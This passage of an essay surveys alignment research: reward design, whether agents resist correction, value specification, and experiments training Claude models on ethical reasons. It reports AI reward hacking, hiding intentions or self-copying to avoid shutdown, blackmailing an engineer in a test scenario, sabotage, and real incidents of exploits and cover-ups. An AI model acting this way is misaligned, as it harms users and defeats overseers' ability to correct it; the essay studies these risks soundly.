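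Byrnes thinks imitating people is the main reason the language models of 2025 were mostly well behaved. He expects this protection to weaken as reinforcement learning makes up more of their training, and to disappear if later AI learns without imitating people. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he also warns that old failures will return in such systems because developers will have to write the reward function in code rather than ordinary language. There is less reason to accept these forecasts if imitation remains a large part of training.

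### Rewards that adapt to the user

David Silver and Richard Sutton are much more optimistic about AI systems that learn mainly by acting in the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they suggest rewarding such systems with quantities that anyone can measure, such as profits, exam results or energy use. They recognize that an agent rewarded for only one of these wouldn't make a good general assistant, so they propose a reward function that adapts to its user.

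Suppose a user asks an agent to help them get fitter. A neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input, and computes a reward from the user's heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. If the user reports feeling exhausted, the network might give less weight to steps and more to sleep. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization at two levels, with the user's feedback as the top-level goal and the measurements below it. A little feedback could then guide a lot of learning. As in Gershman's model, the agent's goals would change while a rule for choosing them stayed the same.

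In an interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver applies the idea to a thought experiment in which an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible covers the world in them. He argues that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice that the paperclips were distressing people and change its behavior. Silver doesn't claim to have the answers and says that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research.

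Byrnes replies that an agent could exploit any of these rewards. It could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, drug the user so they sleep longer, or bribe whoever marks a language exam. Feedback at the top level doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could threaten the user into reporting satisfaction, or change the user to be easier to satisfy, as in Bob's example. Byrnes imagines a system that adjusts the weights on 100 measurements, and argues that if every possible set of weights rewards something dangerous, a cleverer way of choosing between them won't help.

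Developers would notice a tracker on a paint shaker and correct the reward. Byrnes agrees that training a system, watching it and fixing what goes wrong works well today. He expects this to fail once a system plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. A system that predicts its developers may switch it off could hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere, much as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. Rewarding only short-term results would make such plans less attractive, but would also sacrifice the long-term planning that makes these agents appealing.

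Byrnes's reply is convincing against the proposal as it stands, because Silver and Sutton don't explain what would stop an agent from interfering with the feedback. It is weaker as an argument that every possible reward function is dangerous, because he supports that claim with examples and a challenge to readers to write down a function he can't break. The examples also assume that the agent will find and want whatever its reward function scores most highly, which wasn't true of the father who refused the drug.

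### The dilemma over continued correction

Byrnes discusses that difference in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He considers an agent that learns how the world works and separately learns what to want. If rewards keep correcting its desires, those desires will fit the reward function more and more closely, including its flaws. Developers could reduce this danger by stopping the correction while the agent went on learning facts, but they would then be stuck with whatever desires it had when the correction stopped.

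A simple fitness coaching program can illustrate both problems. It gets a reward of 1 for every thousand steps on the user's tracker. Its values start at 0, and it corrects half of each prediction error. One version keeps learning, while developers freeze the other's values after four days.

| What happens | Value to the coach that keeps learning | Value to the frozen coach |
|---|---|---|
| On each of days 1 to 4, the coach urges a walk and the tracker records 8,000 steps | Urging walks: 7.5 | Urging walks: 7.5 |
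| On day 5, the tracker goes through the tumble dryer and records 40,000 steps | Using the dryer: 20 | Using the dryer: 0 |
| On days 6 to 8, the user has a broken ankle and urging walks produces no steps | Urging walks: 0.94 | Urging walks: 7.5 |

The coach that keeps learning now prefers the dryer to walks. The frozen coach ignores the dryer, but it keeps urging someone with a broken ankle to walk. The result also depends on when the developers freeze the coach. If the tracker had gone through the dryer on day 2, they would have frozen a coach that preferred the dryer. Byrnes calls this path-dependence and regards it as the smaller danger of stopping the learning.

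Developers could avoid the trouble with the ankle by giving the coach a desire for the user's health instead of for walks. Byrnes sees a larger danger in broad concepts like health or human flourishing, which are loose bundles of associations. In a new situation, some of those associations may hold while others don't. His example is persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to abandon their faith, which might make them happier but would also take away something they care about deeply. A person unsure what to think can consider the case from several angles and notice how they feel about it. An AI system without similar feelings might form a preference almost at random, or have none.

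Byrnes suspects that we overestimate how well a word like "flourishing" will guide a machine. When we ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, we are partly asking whether it seems good to us, so the answers naturally seem right. A commenter objected that language models can already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions acquired from text and training. Byrnes replied that he might have been thinking about this part of the problem wrongly. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* also treats this kind of reasoning as an important part of alignment.

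An agent might also protect its own desires from correction. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, so the reward of smoking can't change what he wants. He also imagines someone campaigning for nuclear disarmament who turns down a drug that would make them content with the world as it is. We admire such refusals when we share the person's values. A developer trying to correct an AI system's bad values could meet the same kind of refusal.

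Resistance to changes in values isn't inevitable, since people often welcome them as a sign of growing wiser. But the possibility of resistance makes the father's loyalty to his daughter an ambiguous model for AI. The same stability would be useful in a system with good goals and dangerous in one with bad goals.

People may avoid the worst of the dilemma by learning selectively. Byrnes imagines a supernatural being that offers him worse and worse bargains that nobody else will ever know about. Eventually it offers his spouse a bubble tea if he lets it destroy a planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself. An AI system that loses reward only when someone catches it would have no such reason to refuse, and its training might teach it that breaking rules in secret earns reward.

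Byrnes thinks human compassion survives because the brain adjusts its sense of other people mainly when someone is physically present, and keeps using that sense when nobody is there. If so, developers might do better to control the situations in which an AI system's desires can change than to freeze them all at one moment. He says he has no solution to the dilemma.

### Safe motives that aren't human

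Carlsmith thinks human-like values are too high a standard for AI systems. He grants that current methods may produce systems with strange motives, and that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with enormous power could ruin the world. But he wants developers to build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and such systems don't need perfect long-term goals.

When we give goals to a learning system, how it judges actions matters more than what future it considers ideal. A person who objects to lying asks whether what they are about to say is a lie. They may refuse to lie today even if telling the truth will lead them to tell five lies later. Similarly, an AI system could check whether an action follows its instructions, and obey an order to shut down even though it couldn't follow any instructions afterwards.

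A learning system's reasons might be quite unlike a person's. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier that recognizes cats in an unfamiliar way and makes some mistakes no human would, but can still be reliable enough to use on new pictures. He makes the same point with an invented concept, "schmonesty", which leads to honest behaviour in training but differs from honesty in some other cases. The difference would be disastrous only if it led to a serious attempt to seize power in a situation the system actually encountered.

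Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at least one of an AI system's many desires will probably be impossible to satisfy fully, so it will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that even if this gives the system a reason to take over, its objections to doing so and the risk of failure could outweigh that reason. Developers can also restrict what the system is able to do, especially before it becomes much more capable than people.

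Carlsmith separately discusses an important difficulty that the comparison with cats leaves out. A system with a long-term goal may search for a way round its own scruples, whereas an image classifier doesn't look for pictures that will fool it. Suppose the scruples rule out any one harmful plan 99 percent of the time. The system is fairly safe if it considers only one such plan. If it considers 100, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Carlsmith accepts that this problem is serious, and thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems that are smarter than people.

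Carlsmith also draws some comfort from how well language models had generalized by November 2025, but he warns that this could change fast. Evidence since then is less comforting. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These incidents show failures of the restraint his approach depends on, though they don't show that the systems have alien long-term goals.

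### Can any specification of values be enough?

Carlsmith's approach still requires developers to specify what counts as safe behaviour. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no specification of values can be enough to keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable and independent. The argument covers written principles as well as reward functions.

One objection is that records of what people choose don't show what they ought to choose, or even why they chose it. A person who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a moral conviction, following the crowd or misunderstanding the question. This is a fair criticism of training on choices alone, and it resembles the problem of Miriam's vaccination. But children also have to learn values from what people say and do. If the gap between facts and values made this kind of learning impossible, children couldn't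 be brought up well either.

Spizzirri also draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values like liberty and equality have no common scale. A moderator deciding whether to remove an offensive post has to weigh free expression against users' safety, and a principle like "be helpful and harmless" doesn't determine which matters more in that case. Such conflicts are a good reason to doubt that one number captures everything people value. A system could keep a list of acceptable compromises instead of a single ranking, but it would have to pick one when it acted. A wise human moderator would have to do the same, so this problem isn't unique to specifications.

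The argument about new situations is the strongest. Spizzirri considers a system whose developers taught it to be transparent, which then meant explaining its reasoning clearly. The system later learns to give clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. Transparency could now mean giving clear explanations or accurate ones, a distinction the developers had no reason to make earlier. People who rate the explanations may not be able to tell which are accurate, so more ratings won't necessarily help. Consent raises a similar problem when a user agrees to something only because an assistant has spent months winning their trust.

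Spizzirri argues that repeatedly updating the specification would not solve the problem, because each new version will also become outdated. But a series of imperfect versions might be good enough if developers could correct each one before it did serious harm. Laws are often outdated too, and societies manage partly by revising them. The problem becomes much more serious if an AI system can prevent developers from revising its specification, which is Byrnes's concern.

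Spizzirri acknowledges that specifications are very useful in practice, and claims only that they can't by themselves produce "robust alignment", which means keeping the same underlying commitments through new situations and new abilities. People don't reliably meet this standard. Ruth changed her mind about eating pigs, and many of us would think less of her if no argument could have moved her. A standard that allowed for good changes would be more useful, but someone would have to say which changes are good.

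Spizzirri wants researchers to turn from specifying values to "value emergence", so that a system responds to reasons instead of imitating people who do. The paper leaves the details for later work. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests more concretely that developers could treat the reward function as a starting point and raise an AI system much as parents raise a child, talking to it and teaching it through a curriculum before it becomes superintelligent.

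Byrnes agrees that an agent's goals depend on its experiences as well as its rewards, and that developers would have to design the two together. But he thinks no upbringing could make up for a bad enough reward function. He points out that identical twins raised in different families in the same country have remarkably similar personalities, which suggests that parents shape their children less than we tend to think. An AI system that kept learning after its curriculum ended would also be learning in a world its developers didn't control.

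The evidence from twins doesn't settle whether rewards or experiences matter more for AI. Families in the same country give children fairly similar upbringings, while developers could vary an AI system's experiences far more. They could train some systems with the same rewards and different curricula, and others with different rewards and the same curriculum, then compare their behavior in unfamiliar situations. This would at least show which mattered more within the range they tried.

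Designing how a system develops would still require fixed rules to govern how its aims change. Developers could leave some aims open at the start, but they would lose much of their ability to predict which aims the system would end up with.

### Teaching a language model reasons

Experiments on language models can test a modest version of this idea, that learning the reasons for good behaviour works better than copying examples of it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training on older versions of Anthropic's Claude.

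The tests put a model in charge of a task in a fictional organization and gave it a chance to do something seriously wrong. In one, the model read emails showing that an employee called Kyle planned to wipe it and was having an affair. It could threaten to reveal the affair unless Kyle backed down. The other tests gave it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average.

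| Extra training | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much data with such reasoning | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% or less |

Thousands of examples of good behaviour made little difference, even though they closely resembled the tests. Adding ethical reasons helped much more. The advice examples, in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it, were the least like the tests. They helped the most relative to the amount of text, with about a tenth as much as the 10,000 dilemmas.

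The improvement came from what the answers contained, and not simply from practice at giving advice. Claude drafted each answer and then revised it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that revision, the model they trained misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

Separate audits matter more here than the tests, because a model can learn to pass a test without changing much otherwise. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Kutasov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like the tests, had almost stopped using blackmail, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in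 situations unlike its training.

Before a model learned to hold conversations, they also trained it on documents discussing its constitution and on stories about AI characters who behaved well, many of them in ordinary conversations unrelated to blackmail. In one experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In another, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least when that training also rewarded harmless behaviour.

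These results don't closely match either evolution or a person's reward system. Kutasov and colleagues think the models misbehaved mainly because their earlier safety training had covered conversations but not independent work. In an unfamiliar setting, the models fell back on what they had learned from human writing, including stories about dangerous machines. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Better stories and reasons seem to have changed what it expected an AI to do. Ruth's change of mind after reading an argument is a closer human parallel than the father's year of rewards, though she already had feelings about animals before she read it.

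The experiments don't show that the models accept the reasons they give. A model might behave well because it has learned that text containing careful moral reasoning usually ends in a decent decision. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that knew more about the constitution also resorted to blackmail less, so they had learned more than how to recite it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating.

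Seven months later, Lindsey was more pessimistic about alignment training, writing that it "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which showed only that some methods carry over better than others. It is harder to reconcile with the hope that a few good values, once learned, will spread through everything a system does. Lindsey's team now studies how training affects a model's behaviour in new situations, and looks inside models for signs of bad intentions that the models don't put into words.
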